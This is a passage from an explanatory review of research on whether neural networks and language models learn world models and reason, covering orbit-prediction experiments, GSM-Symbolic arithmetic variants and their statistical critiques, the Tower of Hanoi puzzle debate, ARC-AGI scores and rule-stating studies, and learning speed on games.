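Changing the training objective helps somewhat. In *Next-Latent Prediction Transformers Learn Compact World Models* (2025), Teoh, Tomar and colleagues trained networks to predict their own next internal state as well as the next item, which encourages them to summarise the past compactly. Beckmann and colleagues compared two small random-walk networks, one trained this way and one ordinary. The first encoded 94.8% of the streets they tested and the second 81.9%, but the first scored only slightly higher on the two-route test, at 0.56 against 0.52. *Toward Consistent World Models with Multi-Token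 Prediction and Latent Semantic Enhancement* (2026) reports that predicting several turns ahead also improves the two-route score. Increasing the network's size did not help in the same way, since the small ordinary network handled detours better than the large one.

### Orbits without gravity

Kepler described planetary orbits as ellipses, and Newton went further by finding a law that also applied to problems other than predicting orbits. Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, tested whether a network could do the same. They trained a transformer on 10 million simulated solar systems, and it predicted planetary positions in new systems almost perfectly. They then trained it briefly on a small number of true forces and had it predict the rest. If it had learned Newton's mechanics, a few examples should have been enough.

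Its predicted forces were poor. The researchers used a program that searches for formulas to find the law that best fitted the predictions, given the two masses, m₁ and m₂, and the distance between the bodies, r. Newton's law makes the force proportional to m₁m₂/r². The program found a different law in each of five samples:

| Sample | Force proportional to |
|---|---|
| 1 | (sin(1/sin(r − 0.24)) + 1.45) / (1/r + m₂) |
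| 2 | cos(cos(2.19m₁)) |
| 3 | cos(sin(0.48/m₁)) |
| 4 | sin(r + 8569.2 + 1/m₁) |
| 5 | cos(cos(e^m₂)) |

Three of these laws do not include the distance. The search itself worked, because it found Newton's law in all five samples when the predictions came from a simple method with access to the true masses, positions and velocities. Because such a program always returns some formula, the strange results show that the network's predictions did not follow Newton's law, but not that the network had five laws of its own.

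The test was also hard because the network could hardly have learned a planet's mass from its path, a difficulty that has little to do with gravity. A planet's mass affects the force on it but has almost no effect on its path around a much heavier star. Vafa and colleagues partly allowed for this by including two true forces from each test orbit in the extra training. They also tried pairs of bodies with similar masses, but the resulting law was still wrong.

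They gave a smaller version of the task to three large language models, o3, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. Each model received a planet's positions at 450 times and the force at ten of those times, and had to fill in the force at the other 440. Most results were poor. But the prompt did not say that the numbers were forces, and these models are now well behind the best ones.

In *From Kepler to Newton*, Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026) traced part of the failure to the way coordinates were given to the network. The original network received each coordinate as one of 7,000 separate symbols, so it had to learn from the data which symbols stood for neighbouring places. It learned this only roughly, and without accurate positions it could not compute accurate distances. Liu and colleagues gave their networks the coordinates as ordinary numbers instead, and added noise during training so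 that small errors would not build up.

They then varied how many past positions a network could use. Newton's mechanics needs only two, because over a short time step Δt,

next position ≈ 2 × current position − previous position + acceleration × Δt²

and the acceleration depends on where the planet is now. In a network limited to two positions, linear probes could read the force almost perfectly, accounting for 99.9% of its variation. In a network with 100 positions, they accounted for about 90%, but they could read the size and shape of the ellipse almost perfectly. The second network had found something like Kepler's solution, and its long-range predictions were more accurate.

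The experiment was simpler than the original. It used one planet and a star of fixed mass, so it could not test how force depends on mass. Liu and colleagues also relied on probes and did not edit the network's representation of the force to see whether its predictions changed, as Li and colleagues had done with the Othello board. Still, their result shows that a network without Newton's law may have a different model that suits its task better, such as an ellipse, which is good for predicting an orbit but of little use for predicting a force.

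### Distorted maps and curved paths

People's mental maps also contain wrong directions. Fulman, Memduhoğlu and Zipf (2024), in *Distortions in Judged Spatial Relations in Large Language Models*, describe a 1978 experiment in which Albert Stevens and Patty Coupe asked people in San Diego to draw the direction to Reno, Nevada. Most drew a line to the north-east, but Reno is to the north-west. Stevens and Coupe argued that people remember that California is west of Nevada and infer that a city in California must be west of a city in Nevada, rather than remembering the relative positions of all cities.

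Fulman and colleagues put similar questions to language models. GPT-4 was right 33% of the time when the position of a state, country or continent was misleading, and 86% of the time when it was not. It sometimes gave the correct coordinates of two cities and still got the direction between them wrong. There were only 14 questions, and GPT-4 dates from 2023, but the mistake is similar to the taxi network's in that the model did not use information it had.

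People's intuitive physics has comparable gaps. Around 1980, the psychologist Michael McCloskey and his colleagues showed students a drawing of a curved tube lying flat on a table and asked them to draw the path of a ball after it rolled out. The correct path is straight, but many students drew one that kept curving. McCloskey compared their reasoning to the medieval theory of impetus, in which a moving object carries a force that gradually runs out. Later experiments found that people judge such paths much better when they see them animated. Their knowledge of motion, like the taxi network's map, is more accurate than some of their answers suggest.

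People can make these errors and still have mental maps and some knowledge of how balls move. Most taxi drivers would probably fail a test that required identical continuations after every pair of routes. But people can usually correct their mistakes. Someone who is wrong about Reno can look at an atlas, see why, and apply the lesson to Toronto, which is south of Portland, Oregon, although Canada is mostly north of the United States. The networks in these experiments had no comparable way to check their outputs.

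A patchy world model can therefore still count as a world model if it represents the structure of the domain and the system uses it for more than the task it was trained on. The evidence for this is strongest in the Othello network. A transformer that had already learned to predict moves reached 95.6% accuracy when trained further to judge which colour has more discs on the board, compared with 75.4% for one that started from random weights. However, Vafa and colleagues found that networks trained on Othello tend to treat different boards as the same when those boards allow the same next moves, which is enough for predicting legal moves but loses information that other tasks need.

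Beckmann and colleagues found the same grouping in the taxi network and regard it as useful, because it makes many errors harmless. They suggest asking which parts of a domain a network represents, how it uses those representations and when they fail, instead of whether it "has" a world model. These questions have fairly precise answers for the random-walk network. It represents the streets, and it is most likely to lose track of its position when it has already covered a long distance and is still far from its destination.

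## School mathematics problems with altered wording

Language models train on text that includes many school mathematics problems with worked solutions. When a model solves a new problem, it may work out what the problem requires or copy the steps from the solution to a similar one. Researchers try to tell which it is doing by changing a problem in ways that shouldn't matter to anyone who understands it.

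### Fifty versions of each problem

GSM8K is a collection of more than 8,000 school mathematics problems that need only addition, subtraction, multiplication and division. By 2024, the best models solved about 95% of its test problems, but these were public, so some may have been in the models' training data. In *GSM-Symbolic*, Mirzadeh, Alizadeh and colleagues (2024) turned 100 of the test problems into templates with blanks for the names and numbers. They filled in each template 50 times and tested 25 models on these 5,000 problems. Each prompt began with eight worked examples, and the models wrote out their steps.

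They then made another set by adding a clause that sounds relevant but doesn't affect the answer. The first and last rows of this table paraphrase one of their problems, and the middle row is an invented variant.

| Version | Problem | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| Basic | Oliver picks 44 kiwis on Friday, 58 on Saturday and twice Friday's number on Sunday. How many does he have? | 190 |
| Names and numbers changed | Mia picks 31 plums on Friday, 40 on Saturday and twice Friday's number on Sunday. How many does she have? | 133 |
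| Irrelevant clause added | As in the basic version, but five of Sunday's kiwis are smaller than average. | 190 |

Two of the models, Llama3-8B and o1-mini, subtracted the five small kiwis and answered 185.

A third set of problems had extra clauses that change the answer. In one problem, a phone call costs $0.60 a minute for the first ten minutes and $0.50 a minute after that, so an hour-long call costs $31. If the rate drops to $0.30 after 25 minutes, the call costs $24, and adding a 25% discount on bills above $10 lowers that to $18.

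The table shows the percentage of correct answers for some of the models.

| Model | Original 100 problems | Names and numbers changed | Two relevant clauses added | Irrelevant clause added |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-3-mini | 85.0 | 80.7 | 37.5 | 18.0 |
| Llama3-8B (instruct) | 74.0 | 74.6 | 28.3 | 18.6 |
| Gemma2-9B (instruct) | 87.0 | 79.1 | 41.8 | 22.3 |
| Gemma2-27B (instruct) | 92.0 | 88.3 | 63.4 | 30.0 |
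| GPT-4o | 95.0 | 94.9 | 88.0 | 63.1 |
| o1-mini | 93.0 | 94.5 | 89.1 | 66.0 |
| o1-preview | 96.0 | 92.7 | 94.0 | 77.4 |

These results are for models from 2024, and they vary widely even among those. The last two were early reasoning models, which developers train to write out long working before they answer. Adding two relevant clauses to a problem left o1-preview's accuracy almost unchanged, but adding an irrelevant one still lowered it by about 15 percentage points.

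Mirzadeh and colleagues concluded that the models were matching each problem to similar ones from training and imitating the steps. For example, models tended to multiply when a problem mentioned a discount, whatever the context. Showing Llama3-8B eight solved versions of the same problem, without the irrelevant clause, did not help it ignore the clause.

### Small drops and larger numbers

The drop after changing names and numbers is the weakest of these results. *Towards more rigorous evaluations of language models* (Ivanova, Ilievski and Konstantinov, ICLR Blogposts) points out that a score on 100 problems is imprecise. Phi-3.5-mini got 88 of the original problems right, which is compatible with a true success rate of about 80% to 93%. Its average on the altered problems, 82.1%, is within that range. Of the 25 models, only three did significantly worse on the altered problems, and one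 did significantly better.

Two of those four differences may not be real. *GSM-Symbolic* reports exactly the same average and spread on the altered problems for each of Gemma-7b and Llama3-8b as for its instruction-tuned version, although the two versions' scores on the original problems differ. The matching figures look like a copying error. Taking the models together, Ivanova and colleagues found weak evidence of a general decline.

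The altered problems also had larger numbers. In one original problem, 31 building blocks, 8 stuffed animals, 9 stacking rings and a tube of bouncy balls make 62 toys, so the tube holds 14 balls. The template only allows totals from 100 to 500 and tubes of 85 to 200 balls, so it cannot produce the original problem. Larger numbers are harder for people too, but especially for models that do arithmetic with many partial rules. Ivanova and colleagues used Phi-3.5-mini's results on plain addition to estimate that it would get all the arithmetic in this problem right 82.1% of the time with the template's numbers and 86.6% with numbers closer to the original. That 4.5-point gap is most of the model's overall 5.9-point drop, though it comes from a single template.

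Długosz, Oliveira and Díaz-Rodríguez (2026), in *The Importance of Being Statistically Earnest*, confirmed that the numbers in the altered problems were larger across the whole set. They retested 20 of the open models with a statistical method that accounts for differences in problem difficulty, and eight did significantly worse on the altered versions. For four of the eight, the effect was no longer significant once they took the size of the numbers into account. For Phi-2, it disappeared when the model wrote a short program to do the arithmetic. For Gemma-2-9b and Mathstral-7B, the researchers found no explanation other than patterns learned in training.

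Having a model write code to do the arithmetic doesn't always help. *Reasoning, Code, or Both?* (2026) reports that a code-writing method was the least robust to changes to the problems, on problems where the model's own arithmetic was already reliable. If a model misreads a problem, its code will carry out the wrong calculation.

In a later version of their paper, Mirzadeh and colleagues accept that most of the drops are not significant under their critics' assumptions, but they reject those assumptions, which treat each answer as the toss of a biased coin. They argue that when only the names in a problem change, a person should solve either every version or none, depending on whether they understand it, with very few slips on sums this simple. Gemma2-9b solved some versions of a problem but failed others.

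Arithmetic mistakes cannot explain the larger drops. When Gemma2-9B solved problems with two added clauses, 97.1% of the calculations it wrote down were correct. At that rate, it would get through six steps without an arithmetic mistake about 84% of the time, but it solved only 41.8% of the problems.

### Clauses that may not be irrelevant

Ivanova and colleagues found that irrelevant clauses caused a significant drop in accuracy for all 25 models, so this result holds despite the statistical objections. *A Four-Stage Decomposition of Word-Problem Solving and Mechanistic Fragility* (2026) describes a control in which adding neutral padding to the problems changed accuracy by less than two percentage points, so the extra length does not explain the drop.

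Another objection is that some of the clauses were not clearly irrelevant. *Revisiting GSM-Symbolic* (2026), a post on the forum LessWrong, describes a March 2026 replication with GPT-4o, Claude Haiku 4.5 and Claude Opus 4.6. Apple had not released its problems with irrelevant clauses, so Opus 4.6 wrote new ones, 945 of them usable. Across the 945 problems, the models' scores fell about as much as in the original study. GPT-5.5 then kept only the 117 problems whose added clauses it judged truly irrelevant. One rejected clause said that three of a basketball player's baskets were actually worth two points instead of three, which could well change the total. On the remaining 117 problems, scores fell by zero to two points, which could be due to chance.

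The post argues that the models had made a reasonable guess, because people who mention a detail in a problem usually want it used. Newer models cannot explain the small drops, since the GPT-4o tested was the version current in 2024. But a language model, GPT-5.5, decided which clauses to keep, and it may have kept those that language models easily ignore. It kept 12% of the clauses, while Claude Opus kept 36% when it did the same sorting. Human judges would be better at deciding which clauses are irrelevant to people.

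Not every mistake was a reasonable guess. In one of Apple's problems, the task is to work out how much Liam should pay now for some school supplies, given their current prices and the fact that prices were 10% lower last year. The answer is $291, but o1-preview took off 10% and answered $261.90.

Opus 4.6 is the newest model in these tests, and stronger ones have come out since. By late 2026, leading models could prove open research conjectures, so school arithmetic no longer tests the limits of their ability. It can still test how they handle a misleading clause.

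A lower score on altered problems shows that the change disrupted something the model relied on, but not whether that was a memorised solution, reliable arithmetic or the assumption that every number in a problem matters.

A steady score can also be misleading. *The Readout Shortcut* (2026) reports that small models mostly copy their final answer from a particular position in their written steps. When the researchers shuffled those steps on *GSM-Symbolic* problems, two models kept 73% and 81% of their accuracy. The models therefore got many answers right without following the steps in order, and a test of the answers alone would not have revealed this.

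### Puzzles of growing size

Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues (2025), a group at Apple that included several of the same researchers, next looked for a test that relies less on published problems. In *The Illusion of Thinking*, they used four puzzles with fixed rules and increased the puzzles' size step by step.

| Puzzle | Task | Fewest moves |
|---|---|---|
| Tower of Hanoi | Move a stack of n disks to another peg, one at a time, never putting a larger disk on a smaller one | 2ⁿ − 1 |
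| Checker Jumping | Exchange n red and n blue checkers on a line by sliding and jumping | (n + 1)² − 1 |
| River Crossing | Take n actors and their n agents across a river, never leaving an actor with a rival agent unless their own agent is there | Depends on the boat |
| Blocks World | Rearrange n blocks in stacks | Roughly proportional to n |

The researchers mainly compared Claude 3.7 Sonnet with and without long working, and DeepSeek-R1 with DeepSeek-V3, which served as its version without long working. They also tested o3-mini. A simulator checked every move. On small puzzles, the models without long working did as well as the reasoning models or better, but on medium-sized ones the reasoning models were ahead. Beyond a certain size, which varied with the model and the puzzle, every model's accuracy fell to zero. Near that size, the reasoning models also began to write less working,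 although they were well below their length limit. Including a solution procedure in the prompt did not help in the two puzzles where the researchers tried it.

The critics concentrated on the Tower of Hanoi, whose solutions become very long. To move n disks, a player moves the n − 1 smaller ones out of the way, moves the largest, and then moves the smaller ones back on top of it. If M(n) is the number of moves,

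M(n) = 2 × M(n − 1) + 1

The puzzle takes 2ⁿ − 1 moves with n disks, so one disk takes 1 move, two take 3, three take 7 and four take 15. The models had to write out every move. Lawsen (2025) estimated in *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking* that each move takes about ten tokens, the short pieces of text that a model reads and writes.

| Disks | Moves | Tokens for the list of moves |
|---|---|---|
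| 5 | 31 | 310 |
| 8 | 255 | 2,550 |
| 10 | 1,023 | 10,230 |
| 12 | 4,095 | 40,950 |
| 13 | 8,191 | 81,910 |
| 15 | 32,767 | 327,670 |

Claude and the DeepSeek models could write at most 64,000 tokens, so the solution for 13 disks would not fit.

### Length limits and impossible crossings

Lawsen, who credits the AI model Claude Opus with most of the writing, made three main objections. Some of the River Crossing puzzles were impossible, because six or more pairs cannot cross in a boat that holds three people, and the researchers had marked the models wrong for failing to solve them. In the Tower of Hanoi, models sometimes stopped early and wrote that they were doing so to keep the answer from becoming too long. When Lawsen asked several models for a short program that solves the puzzle with 15 disks, they nearly always succeeded, though he ran only a few trials.

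He also noted that small error rates compound quickly. A model that gets each token right 99.99% of the time has only about a 37% chance of writing 10,000 tokens without a mistake.

Shojaee and colleagues dropped the impossible crossings and the towers of more than 12 disks, but they defended their conclusion. The models began to fail at seven or eight disks, where the solution fits easily within the output limit. With eight disks, the first wrong move typically came around move 40 of 255, so the models were making mistakes rather than just stopping early. Models also failed at River Crossing with three pairs, which needs only 11 moves. The researchers also replied that standard solution programs are probably in the training data, so reproducing one shows little about reasoning.

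Claude made more than 100 correct moves in the Tower of Hanoi with ten disks but failed before move 50 with 12. The shortest solution for 12 disks starts by moving the top ten to the third peg, so its first 1,023 moves are the same as the ten-disk solution. If Claude had been following one procedure consistently, it should have got equally far with both towers. Perhaps the expected length of the answer made it less accurate, but that would still be a failure to carry out the procedure.

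Later experiments supported parts of both arguments. Dellibarda Varela, Romero-Sorozabal and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking*, asked Gemini 2.5 Pro for only a few Hanoi moves at a time, starting from the current position. The model still had difficulty at around eight disks, so answer length did not fully explain the problem. *Limits of Emergent Reasoning of Large Language Models in Agentic Frameworks* (2025) reached a similar conclusion with a limit of 30,000 tokens, which no answer reached.

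However, Gemini reliably solved River Crossing with 100 pairs and a boat for four. It did worst with four or five pairs and a boat for three, where few sequences of moves work. The number of moves is therefore a poor measure of difficulty. *Recurrent Reasoning on Symbolic Puzzles with Sequence Models* (2026) argues that how hard a puzzle is to learn also depends on how many moves are available and how local their effects are.

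The remaining disagreement is partly about what counts as reasoning. The models could state a general method for the Tower of Hanoi but could not reliably carry it out without running code. Many people who know the method would probably also make a mistake in 255 moves, but Shojaee and colleagues did not test any people. The models in these experiments date from 2025 or earlier, so the puzzle sizes at which they failed are weak evidence about current models.

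### The captain's age

Mirzadeh and colleagues write that a schoolchild who really understood mathematics would not be confused by a change of names. They did not test their problems on children, but an older experiment shows that a problem's wording can mislead children too. IREM de Grenoble's *Quel est l'âge du capitaine?* (1980) reports that a group of French mathematics educators gave 97 pupils, mostly aged seven to nine, this problem: a boat carries 26 sheep and 10 goats, so how old is the captain? Seventy-six of them calculated an age from the numbers.

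The group then gave similar problems to more classes and asked the pupils what they thought of them. Of the younger pupils, 127 out of 171 took the absurd problems seriously, compared with 23 out of 118 pupils aged about nine to eleven. Wu reports in *26 sheep + 10 goats = a lot of flak* that the problem has since appeared in a Chinese school examination. Education officials there defended it as a test of critical thinking.

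The French pupils took some account of what the words meant. In one class, nine of 28 pupils refused to work out a captain's age from a number of sheep, but then worked out a teacher's age from the seven rows of four tables in a classroom, answering 28. Another pupil had to find the age of a shepherd with 125 sheep and five dogs. Adding gives 130 and subtracting gives 120. The pupil thought both ages rather old, so divided and answered 25.

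These pupils had learned the shortcut of using all the numbers and choosing an operation that gives a believable answer. It works on ordinary school exercises, which nearly always have an answer and seldom include unnecessary numbers. Mirzadeh and colleagues suggest that the models make mistakes for the same reason, having been trained on problems that contained only the necessary information.

Some people keep such habits into adulthood. In the 1990s, the psychologist Mary Hegarty and her colleagues found that university students who were poor at word problems tended to pick out the numbers and keywords such as "less" and calculate straight away. Better students first worked out the situation the problem described. Maria Chiara Passolunghi and her colleagues found that children who were poor at solving problems remembered more of the irrelevant information and less of the relevant information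 than good solvers did.

These comparisons are loose because the people and the models were given different problems. A child who calculates the captain's age is also in a classroom, where the teacher has always set problems that have answers. One boy calculated from a problem about pencils that he was 20. When an adult pointed out that he wasn't, he agreed, but said it was the adult's fault for not giving him the right numbers.

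## Grid puzzles and the rules used to solve them

François Chollet wanted a test in which habits such as using every number in a problem would not help. In *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019), he defined intelligence as how efficiently a learner turns experience and prior knowledge into skill at unfamiliar tasks. To measure it, he introduced the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus (ARC, now called ARC-AGI-1), a set of 1,000 puzzles.

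Each puzzle shows an average of about three pairs of coloured grids. A single rule turns the first grid of each pair into the second, and the solver has to infer the rule and apply it to a new grid. In one puzzle, every connected group of fewer than three cells of the same colour turns green and everything else stays the same. Grids can have up to 30 × 30 cells in ten colours. The solver must produce the whole output grid, and one wrong cell makes the answer wrong.

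Chollet took several precautions against memorisation. Every puzzle has its own rule, so remembering one solution should not reveal another. Most are handmade, because anyone who worked out the program behind machine-made puzzles could solve them all. He kept some puzzles secret for testing. The puzzles also require only knowledge that he considered close to innate, such as how objects hold together, counting to about ten and basic geometry. He still warned that ARC might have "unforeseen vulnerabilities to unintelligent shortcuts".

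### The scores of models and people

ARC-AGI-1 remained difficult for AI systems for about five years. Its successor, ARC-AGI-2, has puzzles that combine several rules or apply one rule repeatedly, and it remained difficult for about one year. The scores in the table come from *ARC-AGI-2* (Chollet, Knoop and colleagues, 2025), *ARC Prize 2025* (2026), *The ARC of Progress towards AGI* (Vahdati, Aioanei and colleagues, 2026) and ARC Prize's *Results*. The hidden puzzles and computing budgets varied, so small differences between scores mean little.

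| Date | System | ARC-AGI-1 | ARC-AGI-2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | Competition winner | 20% | – |
| Early 2024 | Best system | 34% | – |
| Late 2024 | Best competition entry | 55.5% | – |
| Late 2024 | Preview of OpenAI's o3 | 88% | – |
| May 2025 | Public version of o3 | 53% | 3% |
| November 2025 | Best competition entry | – | 24% |
| February 2026 | Gemini 3 Deep Think | 96% | 84.6% |
| November 2026 | GPT-6.2 | 98.5% | 95.8% |

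Some of this progress did not require much abstraction. The successful entries in 2020 mostly searched through huge numbers of small programs until one fitted the examples. Together, they solved 49% of the hidden puzzles. The o3 preview cost thousands of dollars per puzzle at its highest setting. Systems could also practise for the puzzles. Vahdati and colleagues report that the 2025 competition winners needed hundreds of thousands of artificial puzzles to reach 24%.

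The human score of 100% often used in comparisons counts a puzzle as solved if anyone in a group solved it. Two people who attempted the original hidden puzzles scored 97% and 98%, and between them they solved every puzzle. In *H-ARC* (LeGris, Vong and colleagues, 2024), 1,729 people recruited online each attempted a few of the 800 public puzzles, usually five. On average, they solved 59.9% of the training puzzles and 47.8% of the harder evaluation puzzles on the first attempt, and 76.2% and 64.2% within three attempts. Yet 790 of the 800 puzzles were solved by at least one person. About a quarter of the participants on the harder set did not finish, so the three-attempt average for that set could be anywhere from 56% to 69%.

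For ARC-AGI-2, Chollet and colleagues paid 407 people to solve candidate puzzles in a conference room, with a $5 bonus for each success. They kept only puzzles that at least two people had solved, so the 100% figure follows from the selection. Individual attempts at the test grids in the final set succeeded 66% of the time. By late 2026, the best models were therefore well ahead of the average person on both versions. (ARC-AGI-3, the third version, uses interactive games instead.)

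### Asking for the rule as well as the answer

A correct grid does not show which rule the solver used. In *Distinguishing Performance From Competence in Evaluations of Humanlike Abstract Reasoning*, Beger, Yi and colleagues (2025) therefore asked three models to state the rule as well. They used ConceptARC, a simpler set of puzzles built around 16 concepts such as "inside and outside". Each concept has ten puzzles with three test grids each, for a total of 480 tasks.

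The models received the grids either as images or as text, with a number from 0 to 9 for each colour. In some runs they could also write and run Python programs. The human answers came from an earlier study in which people saw images. The table gives the percentage of correct grids, counting one attempt per task for both models and people.

| Solver | Text | Text, with Python | Images | Images, with Python |
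|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | 77.1 | 75.6 | 5.6 | 29.2 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 66.0 | 60.4 | 4.2 | 5.8 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 60.2 | 55.0 | 5.2 | 6.9 |
| People | – | – | 73 | – |

The researchers then sorted the stated rules into three classes. In one puzzle, the intended rule was to remove the top and bottom objects, and the solvers' answers included all three classes.

| Class | Definition | Example |
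|---|---|---|
| Correct and intended | Fits the examples and uses the designers' concept | Remove the top and bottom objects (a person, and Claude in similar words) |
| Correct but unintended | Fits the examples through some other pattern | Sort the shapes by size, then by colour number if sizes are equal, and remove the first two (Gemini) |
| Incorrect | Does not fit the examples | Remove all the smallest shapes (o3) |

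The text version labels colours with arbitrary numbers, such as 1 for blue and 4 for yellow, so a model can put them in order, but a person looking at the picture sees no order. Gemini's rule happened to fit every example but gave the wrong answer on the test grid. An unintended rule can also give the right answer. In another puzzle, the task was to pick the colour in the middle of a row. Claude found the numbers that occurred least often, put them in order and chose the second smallest, which happened to be correct.

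The next table shows the percentage of correct grids that came with each class of rule. The models received the puzzles as text and could use Python.

| Solver | Intended | Unintended | Incorrect | Missing or unclear |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | 72.7 | 20.9 | 6.3 | 0.0 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 72.4 | 19.7 | 7.9 | 0.0 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 80.3 | 9.5 | 9.1 | 1.1 |
| People | 74.0 | 3.2 | 4.1 | 18.8 |

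Of the human rules that were neither missing nor unclear, 91.1% were intended, 3.9% unintended and 5.0% incorrect. This is the main evidence that people found the intended concept more often than the models did, but it depends on the excluded rules being similar to the rest. If none of the excluded rules were intended, people would have found the intended concept about as often as o3.

### Too much credit for text and too little for images

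With text and Python, o3 solved 75.6% of the tasks, but it both solved the task and stated the intended rule in only about 55%. Accuracy therefore overstates how often o3 found the concept the puzzle was meant to test.

With images, by contrast, grid accuracy understates how often the models found the intended rule. o3 stated the intended rule for 40.0% of the tasks but produced the right grid for only 29.2%. For Gemini, the figures were 23.5% and 5.8%. The models often misjudged the size of the grid or put an object slightly out of place, so they could state the right rule and still draw the wrong grid. Python helped o3 most, probably because o3 could use image-processing software to read the grid. Errors in reading the images hid some of the models' competence, much as poor motor control hides what infants know about gravity.

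Even the text scores depend partly on whether the model uses the required answer format. Claude's score rises from 60.2% to 72.5% if correct grids in the wrong format are counted.

### Who decides which rule is right?

The classification depends on people's judgement of what a rule means and what the designers intended. When four of the researchers independently classified 192 rules, pairs of them agreed on 84.8% of the rules on average. When each model was run three times on 48 tasks, its rules stayed in the same class for only a little over half of the tasks, although the overall share of rules in each class was stable.

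A stated rule may also differ from the one the model used, as when Claude described carrying the 1 in a sum it had done another way. Beger and colleagues checked whether each grid followed from the rule given with it. When the puzzles were given as text, it did in 98.1% of o3's answers, 94.5% of Gemini's and 92.4% of Claude's. A match is weak evidence that the model used the stated rule when the grid is correct, because several rules can produce the same grid. It is better evidence when the grid is wrong and the rule is odd, and o3 had so few mismatches that most of its wrong grids must have followed from its stated rules.

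The hardest objection is that an unintended rule may be valid. It fits all the examples, and the colour numbers were part of the models' input. People never saw those numbers, and nobody has tested whether they would use them if they did. Beger and colleagues accept that such rules are not mistakes.

However, the unintended rules led to the correct grid much less often. The published percentages imply that o3 got the grid right about 96% of the time when it stated the intended rule and about 55% when it stated an unintended one. Gemini's figures were almost the same, and Claude's were about 77% and 36%. This comparison is arguably circular, since the designers' rule also determines which grid counts as correct. But someone who explains a task by example usually wants the rule that other people would infer, and a solver that infers a different one will often get the next case wrong.

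A further experiment suggests that newer models' performance depends on which digits represent the grid. Beger and colleagues replaced the ten digits with symbols such as "!" and "?", which leaves every puzzle unchanged. Over two runs on the public ARC-AGI-1 evaluation puzzles, GPT-5.2's average score fell from 79.0% to 65.2%. On ARC-AGI-2, it fell from 23.0% to 15.1%. Beger and colleagues suspect that training on ARC puzzles has made the model's skill depend on the usual digits. Another possible explanation is that unusual symbols are harder for a model to read as a grid.

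### The wrong answers that people share

People also infer rules that the designers did not intend. In *Exploring Human Behavior During Abstract Rule Inference and Problem Solving*, Ahn, Do and colleagues (2026) gave 75 ARC puzzles to 40 people under supervision and to another 220 online. With three attempts per puzzle, the supervised group solved 89.5% and the online group 80.1%. Individual scores online ranged from 13.7% to 100%, even after the researchers excluded anyone who solved ten puzzles or fewer.

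Many wrong answers were identical. In the puzzle about turning small groups green, people who failed on the first attempt often drew one of the same two wrong grids, most of them without hesitation. In another puzzle, people had to complete a rotating pattern by adding a red segment. Fifty-four got it right on the first attempt, but more gave one of three common wrong answers.

People produce the same wrong grid too often for their errors to be random slips. Ahn and colleagues suggest that people share inductive biases, which let them learn from a few examples but lead many of them to the same wrong rule when that rule also fits the examples. ConceptARC's designers presumably share those biases, which would make the intended rule easier for people to find than for a model.

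Practice did not help people find the rules. As the session went on, they started drawing sooner but became slightly less accurate, perhaps because they were tired. This fits Chollet's aim of designing a test that people cannot train for, though two hours of practice is very little compared with the training that the competition entries received.

### Newer models and stricter tests

Later studies have replaced the judges with tests of whether a model can use its rule again. In *ConceptARC at Scale*, Mondorf, Deliège and colleagues (2026) made 1,600 new puzzles with ten test grids each. The best model they tested, Qwen3.5-27B, solved 63.5% of the grids. It solved at least one grid in 93% of the puzzles but all ten in only 23%.

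Given those figures, the model seems to have a reliable rule for some puzzles and a partly working one for many others. If it had a 63.5% chance on every grid, independently of the others, it would solve all ten in only about 1% of puzzles. Mondorf and colleagues also found that the model's internal activity groups puzzles by the operation they require, such as recolouring or moving objects, even when the puzzles look different. They did not alter this activity to see whether the answers changed, so the model may not rely on the grouping.

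A small network trained from scratch did much better when it had more examples. With three examples per puzzle, it solved all ten grids in 2% of the puzzles. With 24, it did so in 58.3%, more than any of the language models, which had seen only three.

Beger, Yi and Mitchell (2026), in *PotARCin*, tested five models, including GPT-5.4, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6, on ARC-AGI-1 training puzzles. Besides solving each puzzle in the usual way, a model had to do five other things with its rule:

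- write a program that carries it out
- judge whether five new pairs of grids follow it
- make up a new pair that follows it
- repair a pair that breaks it
- work backwards from an output grid to a possible input

The models solved 63% to 89% of the puzzles in the usual way but passed all five extra tests on only 21% to 58%. On 50 new puzzles, they passed all five on 1% to 8%. Some of this drop is inevitable, because five tests give more chances to fail than one. But the models also failed to follow rules they had stated correctly. When a model had written a correct program for an ARC-AGI-1 puzzle and then made a mistake on a related test, its answer agreed with its own program only 21.1% of the time.

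Nobody gave people the five tests, so these results do not show that people would do better. Most of the models ran at low reasoning effort, and stronger models have since come out. On the new puzzles, the models had the most trouble rejecting wrong answers that people had made or designed, and accepted between 47% and 71% of them. The researchers acknowledge that some answers they marked as wrong may follow from another rule that also fits the examples.

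## Learning an unfamiliar game

Players of an unfamiliar game have to gather evidence by trying things out, and they can lose a life by guessing wrong, whereas someone solving a grid puzzle has all the evidence at the start. Games therefore suit the study of sample efficiency, which is how little data or practice a learner needs to reach a given level of skill. Early results on games were a major source of the complaint that networks need too much practice. A network that DeepMind published in 2015 needed about 38 days of play to learn each Atari game, while the professional games tester whose scores were used for comparison had practised each game for about two hours.

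### What people know before they start

In 2018, Rachit Dubey and colleagues at the University of California, Berkeley, measured how much people's existing knowledge speeds them up when they play a new game. They built a platform game in which a figure has to climb ladders, avoid spikes and monsters, pick up a key and reach a door. Players got no instructions, but on average they finished in under two minutes. The researchers then changed how the game looked without changing its rules. In one version, plain coloured squares replaced the key, the spikes and the other objects. Other versions hid which surfaces the figure could stand on, or made identical objects look different. When the researchers combined these changes, players needed over 20 minutes.

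Knowing what a key is for mattered less than the more general assumptions that anything that stands out from the background is worth investigating and that things that look alike behave alike.

The researchers also trained a network on the game by reinforcement learning, which rewards outcomes instead of showing correct answers. Disguising the key and the spikes made little difference to how long the network took to learn, because it had started with no information about what a key is for. Comparing a person's two minutes with a network's whole training therefore does not separate learning speed from prior knowledge.

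### Two hours of practice on Atari

EfficientZero V2, which Shengjie Wang and colleagues published in 2024, starts each game with random weights and still learns from about as much play as the human tester had. On the usual version of the test, a system gets 100,000 decisions in each of 26 Atari games. At four screen frames per decision and 60 frames per second, that is about 1.9 hours of play. Researchers put the games on one scale with this formula:

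normalised score = (system's score − random play) / (human score − random play)

Random play scores 0 and the human tester 100%. EfficientZero V2 averaged about 243%, with a median of about 129%. It learns from so little play by planning inside a model of the game that it builds as it goes:

1. One part of the network turns the latest screens into a list of numbers, the internal state.
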